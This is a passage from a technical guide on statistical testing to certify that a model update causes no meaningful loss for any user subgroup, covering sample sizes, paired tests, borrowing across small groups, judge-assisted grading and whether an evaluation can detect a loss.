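Zhang and colleagues simulated this with up to 100 candidates, all harmful, with a true loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. Each candidate was tested on its own 2,048 observations. With 100 candidates and no correction, the developer released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, even though each test's error rate was within the 5% limit. Dividing that limit by the number of candidates reduced harmful releases to 3.0% of trials. The simulated results were independent, but real checkpoints from the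 same training run tend to make similar mistakes, so the increase in false releases would probably be smaller in practice.

The developer has three ways to keep the false release rate at 2.5%:

- It can divide the error rate among the candidates. With ten candidates, each would have to pass at 0.25% in every group, which means a multiplier of 2.81. The developer does not have to divide again by the number of groups, and it can release whichever passing candidate it likes best.
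- It can fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 2.5% and stop at the first failure. It can then release any candidate that passed before that point. Some developers blend the weights of the old and new models, and they could start with the blend closest to the incumbent, which is least likely to cause a large loss.
- It can choose one candidate using separate development data, then test only that candidate on fresh data at the full 2.5%.

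Choosing a model on separate data allows an unlimited search, because the final test plays no part in the choice. Zhang and colleagues searched up to 441 blended models this way in simulations and had no harmful releases in 4,000 trials under any of nine settings. However, part of that result is due to their very cautious final test rather than the separate data.

Repairing a candidate after it fails creates another candidate. Suppose a candidate fails for Welsh speakers, and the developer retrains it with more Welsh text and reruns the same certification tasks. The retrained model may pass partly because the developer adjusted it to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the attempt after a failure and keep the incumbent. A new attempt needs fresh data or a plan for repeated testing made in advance, and it also uses more of any error budget set for a series of releases.

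## Work out how much data each subgroup needs

Testing every group at 2.5% limits the chance of a false release, however little data the developer has. But with too little data, a harmless candidate will almost never pass. The developer can calculate in advance how many tasks each group needs to give a harmless candidate a good chance of passing, commonly 90%.

### The sample-size formula

When both versions attempt the same task, the difference in their scores is −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, +1 if only the candidate succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Here r is the discordance rate, d is the true difference in success rates, m is the margin and n is the number of tasks.

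1. The task-by-task differences have variance r − d², which is close to r when d is small. The standard error of their average is therefore about √(r/n).
2. A group passes if its estimated difference is at least 1.96 standard errors above −m.
3. The estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors below d only 10% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, d must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors above −m.
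4. Setting d + m equal to 3.24 × √(r/n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × r/(d + m)² ≈ 10.5 × r/(d + m)².

For a different error rate or target, only the two multipliers change. An 80% chance of passing, for example, replaces 1.28 with 0.84.

In the running example, the discordance rate r is 10% and the margin m is 2 points. If the candidate makes no net difference to any group's results, each group needs about 2,630 tasks. The table shows how this number changes with m and r.

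| Discordance rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,250 | 1,310 | 580 |
| 10% | 10,500 | 2,630 | 1,170 |
| 20% | 21,000 | 5,250 | 2,330 |

The number of tasks needed depends on the sum of the margin and the true difference. A candidate that gains 1 point is 3 points from the edge of the margin and needs only about 1,170 tasks. One that loses 1 point is still acceptable, but it needs about 10,500.

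Schumi and Wittes note that planners of drug trials usually assume the two treatments are equally good, and that the required sample is considerably smaller if the new one is slightly better. But a developer who counts on a gain may collect too little data. If the developer collects 1,170 tasks expecting a 1-point gain, and the candidate performs the same as the current model, the group passes only 58% of the time.

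A developer with a fixed number of tasks can solve the formula for the margin instead. For 150 tasks, the result is the margin of about 8 points mentioned earlier (3.24 × √(0.10/150) = 8.4 points). Published evaluations can be this small. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which compares language models on a benchmark of typed decisions, calculates that one 111-item part has 80% power only for differences of about ten points or more between two runs of the same training recipe.

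### Running both versions on the same tasks

If the two versions answered different tasks, some of the difference between them would come from one version getting harder tasks. The variance would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 instead of 0.10, and each version would need about 8,400 tasks. The developer would have to grade 16,800 answers per group, compared with 5,260 when both versions answer the same 2,630 tasks.

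Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed more when the two versions behave alike. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, with a median discordance rate of 12%. At that rate, a test with a 2-point margin, a 5% error rate and 80% power requires 1,855 tasks with pairing and 7,722 per version without it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons among five models from three developers, in which pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of only 2.15.

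Singh's sample sizes give 80% power only for a one-sided test like the one in the running example, although he presents them as sizes for equivalence tests. An equivalence test must also rule out a 2-point gain, which lowers its power to about 60%.

Kotawala also warns against taking a sample size based on the variance of one version's scores and scaling it down for the correlation between the versions, because this leaves out the other version's variance. In his example, which tests for a difference between success rates of 65% and 60%, this shortcut gives 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028.

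### Finding the discordance rate

The developer needs to know the discordance rate before it can plan the evaluation, and it can't reliably infer that rate from the difficulty of the tasks. In Singh's data, the median rate was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. At a 2-point margin, the developer therefore needs 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA.

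Some discordance remains even when the model has not changed. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of answers switched between right and wrong, probably because of tiny rounding differences. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A new model version usually changes far more answers. The counts in Sheng and Lu's comparison of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 imply a discordance rate of about 18% on MMLU-Pro. At that rate, each group would need about 4,700 tasks.

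A pilot study can estimate the discordance rate, which is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a plan for comparing models across languages, with a 2-point non-inferiority margin for accuracy and a 90% power target. It sets aside separate questions for a pilot, partly to estimate discordance. But a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the versions disagree on 10 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the discordance rate runs from about 5% to 18%, so the required number of tasks could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 4,600.

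The developer can also revise the estimate during the evaluation. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) studies how a medical trial can do this without revealing which treatment is doing better. A model developer could have a program count the disagreements in the first 1,000 tasks and report only the total. If the versions disagreed on 16% of tasks instead of the expected 10%, the developer would raise the target from 2,630 to about 4,200. The total does not show which version performs better, so the developer has little opportunity to steer the result.

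### Passing in every group at once

A harmless candidate is released only if it passes in every group, and the chance of that, called joint power, can be much lower than its chance of passing in any one group. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must succeed on two independent endpoints. With 80% power for each, it succeeds on both 64% of the time. With 20 independent groups and a 90% chance of passing in each, joint power is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

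For a 90% chance that all 20 groups pass, each group must pass with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%. This raises the multiplier from 1.28 to 2.56, so each group needs about 5,100 tasks. The total is roughly 102,000 tasks, with each task run on both versions. If the candidate truly gains 1 point in every group, about 2,270 tasks per group are enough.

The FDA advises drug companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two endpoints, because doing so reduces statistical power. A model developer can't easily follow that advice, because limiting the test to two subgroups would leave out most of those the certificate is meant to cover.

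The simulations by Zhang and colleagues show how quickly joint power falls and how more data restores it. The table gives the share of trials in which a candidate with a true gain of 1 point in every group passed their exact non-inferiority test. The test used a tolerance of 2 points and an error rate of 5%.

| Observations per group | 1 group | 8 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
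| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that chance errors in different groups are independent. If groups share users or tasks, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so a candidate is more likely to pass in all of them. With 32 groups and 512 observations, Zhang and colleagues found that joint power rose from 24% to 63% when the groups shared half of their underlying randomness, and to 96% when they shared all of it. In the running example, perfect correlation would raise joint power from 12% to 90% with no extra tasks.

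A developer could create some correlation by translating the same tasks into every language, but the translations might not resemble what each group asks. It is safer to plan without relying on correlation. If each group has at most a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that any of the 20 fails is at most 10%, however the groups' results are related. This takes about 5,140 tasks per group, compared with 5,100 if the results are assumed to be independent.

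Even this plan assumes the candidate changes nothing. Suppose one group truly loses 1 point, which is within the margin, and the other 19 stay the same. With 5,100 tasks, that group passes only 62% of the time, and the chance that all 20 pass falls to about 56% if the groups are independent. The developer could use more tasks for groups where development data suggest a small loss.

### Tests for detecting a loss

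McNemar's test, from 1947, is the best-known test for paired yes-or-no results. If b is the number of tasks on which only the incumbent succeeds and c is the number on which only the candidate does, the test statistic is (c − b)/√(b + c). A value below −1.96 is evidence of a loss at the one-sided 2.5% level.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version of this test, which can detect very small losses given enough data. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 questions, before and after lowering the numerical precision of part of its computation. The two versions differed on 4.2% of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points, with a p-value of 2.5%. This is fairly weak evidence, because their procedure flags a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%. The evidence was much stronger for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell by 0.8 points on 25,282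 questions, with a p-value of about 0.002%. The procedure did not flag any of four versions that should have been equivalent to the original.

This is still a test for harm rather than non-inferiority. The 95% interval for the 0.3-point loss runs from about −0.56 to −0.02 points, so the updated model is detectably worse but would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin.

That interval covers all the questions together. If the developer divided them equally among 20 groups, each group would have about 1,010 questions. At the same discordance rate, a harmless candidate would pass in any given group 88% of the time, but in all 20 groups only about 7% of the time.

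To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. They ran one model ten times with some randomness and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions always had the same result. Dropping those questions cut the test set by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions. This method is useful for detecting a loss but less suitable for a certificate, because the dropped questions might contain losses that the test would miss. The developer would also have to widen the margin, because the same number of lost tasks is a larger share of a smaller set.

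### Tests with a margin

McNemar's test cannot simply be adapted to test for a 2-point loss instead of no loss, because the expected split of disagreements then depends on the discordance rate. If the two versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version. If the candidate loses exactly 2 points, 60% of disagreements go against it when the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, but 55% do when they disagree on 20%.

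*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes Nam's score test as the standard solution. The test finds the rates of newly failed and newly solved tasks that best fit the data if the true loss equals the margin, m. It uses those rates to calculate the standard error, and the group passes if its estimate is far enough above −m. With a margin of zero, this becomes McNemar's test. Tango's confidence interval always gives the same result as the score test.

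In large samples, Nam's test gives almost the same answer as the simple formula √(r/n). With 2,600 tasks and 130 disagreements in each direction, the estimate is 3.18 standard errors above −2 points under Nam's test and 3.22 under the formula. The difference matters when disagreements are few. If the versions agree on all of the first ten tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and would certify the group at any margin. Nam's test needs 189 tasks without a disagreement to certify a group at a 2-point margin.

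*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a paired score test on compressed coding models, with 542 tasks, a 3-point margin and a 5% error rate. After a Holm correction, the p-values for three model sizes were 5.1%, below 0.1% and 5.1%, so two of the three narrowly failed. The two that failed might well be acceptable, because under the sample-size formula, 542 tasks give 80% power only if the discordance rate is below about 8%, even without the correction.

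Both Nam's test and the simple formula rely on a normal approximation, which can let the error rate rise slightly above its target. Exact tests avoid this but can be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a 5% target:

| Version of McNemar's test | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
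|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result when calculating the p-value. It isn't guaranteed to stay within the target, but it did in every scenario, and it needed fewer pairs than the exact test for the same power. The gap between the two tests narrows as samples grow. With 500 tasks and a planned power of 80%, Kotawala found a median power of 76% for the exact test and 79% for the approximate and mid-p versions. Neither study tested a margin other than zero, so a developer with small groups should simulate its own test at the edge of the margin before relying on it.

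### The price of a stronger guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores, provided that the scores fall within a known range and the tasks are independent. For differences between −1 and +1, the lower confidence limit is the estimate minus √(2 ln(1/α)/n), where n is the number of tasks and α is the error rate. The inequality also covers partial-credit scores, which McNemar's and Nam's tests do not.

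That expression does not include the discordance rate, so the bound is equally wide whether the two versions almost always agree or often differ. In the running example, a harmless candidate would need about 24,400 tasks per group to have a 90% chance of passing, compared with 2,630 under the normal approximation.

This is the main reason every run of the handwritten digits experiment by Zhang and colleagues kept the old network. The experiment had 35 to 37 images per digit and a 3-point tolerance. In the first version, further training on only the digits 0 to 4 cut average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%, and blending the weights of the old and new networks brought it back to about 94.9%. The final test of each blend used Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% error rate.

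With 36 images, the lower limit is 41 points below the estimate. A blend therefore had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is right more than 90% of the time. In the second version, the further training covered all ten digits, but the better type of blend still averaged only 95.7%. Just bringing the lower limit within 3 points of the estimate would take about 6,658 images per digit.

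Even with a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, 36 images of a digit were too few to rule out a 3-point loss at a 5% error rate. An update that breaks 3% of that digit's images would still match the incumbent on all 36 with probability 0.97³⁶, or 33%.

### Harms too rare to observe

The same reasoning applies to rare harms, such as dangerous medical advice, which may not occur during an evaluation. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If there are no cases in 300 conversations, the upper limit is about 1%, and one case raises it to about 1.6%.

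At the 2.5% error rate of the running example, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful releases in 4,000 trials of their simulated search over blended models, and at this error rate they report an upper limit of 0.092% on the rate of harmful releases.

To show that a candidate gives dangerous advice in fewer than 0.1% of a group's conversations, the developer would need about 3,700 conversations with no such cases. Even a candidate with a true rate of 0.05% would fail 84% of the time by giving dangerous advice at least once in a sample of that size.

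The rule of three gives an upper bound on the candidate's rate, which is also an upper bound on its increase over the incumbent. But if the incumbent already gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations, showing that the increase is at most 0.03 percentage points requires comparing the two versions directly. If they give dangerous advice in different conversations, the discordance rate is about 0.2%. The sample-size formula then gives about 230,000 conversations per group for a 90% chance of passing in just one group.

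## What to do when a subgroup is too small

Some groups are too small to supply the thousands of tasks that a certificate requires. Drug companies face the same problem with rare diseases, some of which affect fewer than 100 people in the EU. The EMA's *Guideline on Clinical Trials in Small Populations* (2006), which the EMA still lists as current, offers ways to use ordinary methods more efficiently but no special methods for small trials. A model developer can likewise look for more data from the group, get more information from each task, or add assumptions. It makes sense to try these in roughly that order.

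### More tasks from the group

If Welsh speakers send 0.2% of an assistant's requests, a random sample of 100,000 requests will include only about 200 of theirs. The developer can oversample them by sorting requests by group and drawing 3,000 from Welsh speakers. Each group has its own test, so the unequal sampling rates don't bias the test results. But they would bias an overall average unless the developer weights each request by the inverse of its chance of selection.

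The sample within the group must still be random. Suppose the developer fills the Welsh sample partly from complaints, so that requests the incumbent failed are twice as likely to be included as the others. If the incumbent fails 20% of requests, and the candidate newly fails 7% and newly solves 3%, the true loss is 4 points. The biased sample counts the newly solved requests double, so the measured loss is (7 − 2 × 3)/1.2, or about 0.8 points.

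In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) show that treating a non-random sample as random can bias the estimates. Using conversations whose users had rated every response, they sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others and ignored this difference in the analysis. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

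Oversampling stops working when the requests run out. The developer can then take several requests from each user, but requests from the same person tend to be similar. With ten requests from each of 150 users and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same user, the 1,500 tasks provide as much information as 1,500/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 790, independent tasks.

The developer can also pay Welsh speakers to write new tasks. This works only if the commissioned tasks resemble the group's actual requests. Writers may produce tidy, self-contained questions, while real users mix Welsh with English or write in dialect, and the candidate may fail mostly on those requests. Comparing success rates on real and commissioned tasks is a weak check, because 150 real tasks are enough to estimate the incumbent's success rate only to within about 6 points. It is safer to state that the certificate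 covers only "tasks that Welsh speakers wrote for this evaluation".

### More information from each task

If half of the variance in the running example comes from answers that change between runs, running each version ten times per task and averaging the results cuts the variance from 0.10 to 0.055. The group then needs about 1,450 tasks instead of 2,630. Extra runs cannot reduce the variation between tasks, so a hundred runs would help only slightly more than ten.

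A finer score can help too. The EMA notes that continuous outcomes usually need smaller samples than outcomes split into success and failure. But the developer then has to justify a margin on that scale, such as a loss of 0.2 on a five-point rating.

Adjusting for covariates removes some of the chance imbalance in a sample. Suppose 40% of the group's requests involve long documents but 50% of the sampled ones do. If the candidate does worse on long documents, the sample exaggerates the loss, and reweighting long documents to 40% corrects this. The required number of tasks falls by the share of variance that the covariate explains. That share is likely to be small, because running both versions on the same tasks already removes most of the effect of task difficulty. A covariate that explains 10% of the remaining variance would reduce the 2,630 tasks by about 260. The EMA advises against including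 too many factors, and the developer should choose them before seeing the results.

The developer can also collect data in stages and stop early if the evidence is strong. Applying the usual 2.5% test twice, halfway and at the end, raises the error rate to about 4.2%. The Pocock method corrects for this by using a stricter multiplier at every look, 2.18 instead of 1.96 for two looks. In the running example, the developer would test after about 1,450 tasks and, if necessary, again after 2,890. A harmless candidate passes at the first look 59% of the time, so the average number of tasks falls to about 2,040.

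That saves money when tasks are costly, but it doesn't help a group that has only 1,450 tasks in total. The developer would do better to plan a single test for that group, because a harmless candidate would then pass 67% of the time.

Staged collection can also be used to find the worst-performing group. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses early results to decide which group to evaluate next, and found the worst-performing group in US census data after about 100 group evaluations. This kind of search does little evaluation of groups that look fine, so it does not certify them.

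### Borrowing from other groups

If 19 groups have plenty of data and all do about equally well with the candidate, it seems reasonable to expect something similar for the twentieth. Hierarchical models formalize this expectation by treating each group's true change as a draw from a common distribution and pulling noisy estimates toward the average.

Suppose Welsh speakers have 150 tasks, which show a loss of 4 points with a standard error s of 2.6. The average over groups is a gain of 1 point. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true changes between groups. The weight on the group's own data is

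w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The combined estimate is w × (−4) + (1 − w) × 1, with a standard error of s√w. If τ is 1 point, w is 1/(1 + 6.76), or 0.13, and the estimate is about +0.4, with a standard error of 0.93 and a lower limit of about −1.5. Welsh speakers pass, although the only data from them show a loss of twice the margin. If τ is 3 points, w is 0.57, the estimate is −1.9 and the lower limit is −5.7, so they fail.

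The table treats the average as known exactly. Its last two columns show what the group's own estimate must be for the group to pass, and how often the group would pass if its true loss were exactly 2 points.

| Assumed variation between groups (τ) | Combined estimate | Lower limit | Own estimate needed to pass | Passes with a true loss of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.4 | −1.5 | −8.1 | 99% |
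| 2 points | −0.9 | −4.0 | +1.3 | 10% |
| 3 points | −1.9 | −5.7 | +2.5 | 4% |
| No borrowing | −4.0 | −9.1 | +3.1 | 2.5% |

With τ at 1, this test is more lenient than the no-detected-harm rule, which at least blocks a group whose estimated change is below −7.1 points. A group that truly lost 5 points would pass 88% of the time. It would pass even with no tasks, because the assumption alone puts its change between about −1 and +3 points. The FDA describes the same danger in trials on children that borrow data from adult trials. Unless the analyst discounts the adult results, they may meet the success criteria by themselves.

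The result changes from pass to fail when τ reaches about 1.2 points, and there are too few other groups to tell whether τ is above or below that value. Even if the developer knew the true changes in all 19 other groups exactly, and those changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 points.

Past updates could provide more evidence. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, separates the variation in accuracy due to a language itself from the variation due to how a particular model handles that language. Only the second kind is relevant to τ and worth looking for in past updates, because difficulty shared by every model cancels out when the developer compares two versions.

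Borrowing also cannot increase power without raising the error rate. In the table, it only changes the threshold that the group's own estimate has to clear, so the developer could get exactly the same decisions by running the ordinary test at an error rate of 4%, 10% or 99%. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore compares a test that borrows outside data with an ordinary one run at the same inflated error rate. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) notes that strict control of the error rate generally rules out any gain in power, and proposes allowing an explicit, justified increase in the error rate instead.

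Some statisticians accept a higher error rate when they test one drug in several small patient groups at once. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026), in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials*, tune designs that borrow more information between groups when the groups' results look similar. Some of their tuning criteria penalize a design heavily only if its error rate in some group reaches 20%. They also show by counterexample that no design is best in every scenario. These methods are still rare. A recent review they cite found only 12 trials that borrowed information between arms.

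The case for borrowing is stronger when the aim is to estimate the change in each group. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, found that borrowing reduced the average squared error in every scenario they simulated and was better at identifying a subgroup in which the drug did not work. Kawano and colleagues also got better estimates and intervals on both a benchmark and real traffic. But a method can lower the average error over 20 groups while making the estimate worse for the one group that differs from the rest, and a certificate has to cover that group too.

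Borrowing assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger or smaller effect in any particular group. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) gives the example of a cancer drug aimed at a molecular target. Patients with the target should benefit more than patients without it, so the two groups are not exchangeable. Many groups on a developer's list are not exchangeable for the same reason. If Welsh speakers are on the list because the new training mix contains less Welsh, the developer already has a reason to expect them to do worse than average.

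One partial remedy, suggested by the FDA, is to include known causes of difference in the model, such as the cut in training text, and borrow only to estimate the differences that remain. Another, from Kawano and colleagues, lets groups borrow mainly from related groups in a taxonomy, so Welsh could borrow from other languages with little training data. A third, from Wolbers and colleagues, uses a prior that pulls most groups strongly toward the average but lets a few differ from it if the data support this. With 150 tasks, however, the data will seldom be strong enough to show that a group is unusual.

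The FDA also asks companies to report how much information the assumptions add, as an effective number of patients. In the running example, setting τ to 1 point adds the equivalent of 0.10/0.01², or 1,000 tasks, compared with the 150 that Welsh speakers supplied. Setting it to 3 points adds about 110.

Regulators have not settled how much borrowing to accept. The FDA's draft allows some trials to succeed on the probability that the drug works, given the data and the assumptions, without holding the type I error rate to 2.5%. Europe's 2006 guideline describes Bayesian methods as a way of "adding assumptions" to data and asks companies to try several reasonable assumptions. The EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that the agency's position on confirmatory trials is unclear and lists the loss of type I error control among the open questions. The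 EMA plans a draft answer for September 2027 and a final one for June 2028. The concept paper also mentions "tipping point" analyses, which a developer could adopt now by publishing the value of τ at which the decision changes. For example, knowing that Welsh speakers pass only if τ is below 1.2 points would help readers judge how much to trust the result.

### Automatic labels corrected by human ones

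Sometimes a group sends plenty of requests, but the developer can find few people to grade the answers. Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human grades with many automatic ones. It assumes less than borrowing does, because it uses only data from the group. Suppose Welsh speakers have sent 5,000 requests and the developer can afford human grading for 300:

1. A language model acting as judge grades both versions on all 5,000 requests and finds an average gain of 0.5 points.
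2. Human graders assess a random 300 of them. On these, the judge finds a gain of 0.7 points and the humans find a loss of 1.3, so the judge is 2 points too favorable to the candidate.
3. The corrected estimate is 0.5 − 2.0, a loss of 1.5 points.

The analyst can also give the judge's grades a weight between 0 and 1. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not cause false certificates, provided that the human-graded requests are a random sample.

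The judge adds more precision when it better tracks the *difference* between the two versions, which is harder than grading single answers. The table assumes that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent and that the analyst uses the best weight.

| Judge's accuracy on each answer | Correlation with human grades on the difference | What 300 human-graded tasks are worth |
|---|---|---|
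| 90% | 0.51 | 400 tasks |
| 95% | 0.68 | 530 tasks |
| 99% | 0.91 | 1,360 tasks |

A judge that is right 95% of the time wrongly reports a difference on about 8.6% of all tasks, nearly as many as the 10% on which the two versions truly differ. Even with the 99% judge, the group falls far short of 2,630 effective tasks. The effective number of tasks is useful to publish, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the ratio of effective to actual labels as its main measure of what a judge contributes.

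*No Free Lunch* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee any gain when automatic and human labels correlate weakly. The analyst has to estimate the best weight from the human labels, which are scarce in the cases where the method is most valuable. Kawano and colleagues estimate one weight from all the groups together, which is a fairly safe way to borrow across groups because a wrong weight mostly widens the interval. A developer can use the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to check in advance whether the judge is worth using. These formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the judge is uninformative. The developer can also choose more carefully which answers to send to human graders, and *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) covers ways to do this, all at once or in batches, when the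 aim is to compare subgroups.

### Estimates without human labels

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) applies a non-inferiority test to unlabeled user data to check whether a classifier is less accurate on that data than on its labeled test set. A second, simple model uses signals such as the classifier's confidence to predict the probability that each answer is correct. The method averages these probabilities over each dataset and tests whether the user's average is lower by more than a margin. The output is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a lack of data cannot produce a pass.

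The filter worked well on satellite images. With the margin set at zero, it never marked the data as suitable in about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. A developer could adapt it to a model update by predicting how often each version is right on the Welsh requests.

The guarantee holds only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated for the group. Suppose they overstate the incumbent's success rate among Welsh speakers by 1 point and the candidate's by 4. A true loss of 4 points then looks like a loss of 1, and with enough unlabeled requests the candidate will almost certainly pass. Pouget and colleagues correct the margin for this miscalibration. In this example, the corrected margin would be 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the candidate would have to look at least 1 point better than the incumbent to pass.

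The correction requires knowing both errors, which takes labeled data from the group. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labeled sample from time to time, but 150 labeled tasks would leave the correction uncertain by several points. They state that the method guarantees nothing about false passes unless the calibration errors are limited. In 6,300 of their experiments, the predictions often overstated accuracy on the user's data, and the overstatement tended to grow as true accuracy fell. It grew more slowly than accuracy fell, so most wrong decisions came when the drop in accuracy was close to the allowed margin. A developer with a 2-point margin and a small group is likely to be in that position. The filter is better suited to warning that a group may be harmed than to certifying that it is not.

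### Changing the claim

If none of this provides enough evidence, the developer can merge the group with others and certify the merged group instead. Three language groups with 900 tasks each have 2,700 together, enough for one test with a good chance of passing. But the certificate then covers only the merged group's average. If Welsh speakers make up a third of the merged group and lose 5 points while the others stay the same, the average loss is 1.7 points and the group can pass. If they make up a tenth, they could lose almost 20 points and the group could still pass. The developer should therefore name the merged group on the certificate and not describe Welsh speakers as certified. It should also choose which groups to merge before seeing results, and pick ones that the update is likely to affect in the same way.

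Alternatively, the developer can keep the group separate and state a wider margin. With 500 tasks, a harmless candidate has a 90% chance of passing at a margin of about 4.6 points. The claim is still about Welsh speakers, but it is weaker. For users who send 30 tasks a month and lose 10 minutes to each failure, the wider margin allows a loss of about 14 minutes a month instead of 6. The certificate should show both figures, along with the margin the developer would have set if it had enough data. Otherwise, readers may think every group met the same standard.

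The remaining option is to declare the group uncertified, so that the certificate covers only the other 19 groups. The developer should decide this from the number of tasks available, before seeing how the candidate performs. Removing a group after a bad result would require a correction such as Holm's. Whether to release the candidate without certifying that group is a separate decision.

A group that is too small to certify is still worth testing. The EMA considers that a low-powered controlled trial may be better than none, and it expects more data after approval when the evidence is limited. The developer can run the 150 Welsh tasks, publish the interval, and keep collecting requests for the next update. An interval from −5 to +5 points would not reassure Welsh speakers much, but they could see how uncertain the developer is about the update's effect on them.

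## Make sure the evaluation could show a loss

Even a group with thousands of tasks can pass by mistake if the evaluation doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Suppose a faulty grading script marks every answer as correct. Both versions of the model would then score 100%, the estimated difference would be zero, and a few hundred tasks would be enough for every group to pass.

Medical statisticians call a trial's ability to show a difference, if one exists, its assay sensitivity. In its 2025 draft, the EMA explains that this matters more in non-inferiority trials than in trials that aim to show an improvement, because careless measurement tends to make two treatments look alike. That makes it harder to prove that a drug is better, but easier to show that it is not much worse. The 2.5% error rate does not account for this bias, because it covers only chance variation in which tasks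 the developer sampled. The EMA adds that the size of the bias is usually unknown, and that doubtful sensitivity can make a trial impossible to interpret.

### Tasks that cannot reveal the loss

Two versions will look alike on tasks that both always solve or both always fail. Suppose the candidate loses 3 points on a group's real requests, and the developer runs 2,630 tasks. If all of them are real requests, the group passes about 0.02% of the time. If half are textbook questions that both versions always solve, the loss across the set is only 1.5 points, and the group passes about 21% of the time. The textbook questions also halve the discordance rate, so the sample-size formula makes the evaluation look more powerful than it would without them. Easy tasks belong in the set only in proportion to how often users send them.

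An evaluation can also miss a loss because its tasks are the wrong kind, even if they are the right difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two examples from spring 2026 involving its coding assistant. In the first, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, so it shipped the change on April 16. While investigating users' complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

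The second was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After such a pause, the assistant discarded its earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff using the product did not catch the bug. A test task that runs without a long pause could not trigger it.

Scoring only the final result can also hide mistakes. Anthropic's evaluations missed an earlier decline in Claude's performance partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). As with retries, the recovery may still take up the user's time.

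Some harms build up too slowly for a short test to detect. A tutoring assistant that gives away answers may help students finish more exercises today but leave them worse prepared for an exam in two months. An evaluation that scores single replies could record this as an improvement. The developer needs to either follow students until the exam or measure an outcome that earlier research has linked to exam results.

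### Errors by the grader

Suppose a grader rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of incorrect ones. The incumbent solves 80% of a group's tasks and the candidate 77%. The grader will report these success rates:

- Incumbent: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65.0%
- Candidate: 0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.25 = 63.5%

The 3-point loss now appears as 1.5 points, which is inside the 2-point margin. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by

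J = (share of correct answers accepted) + (share of incorrect answers rejected) − 1,

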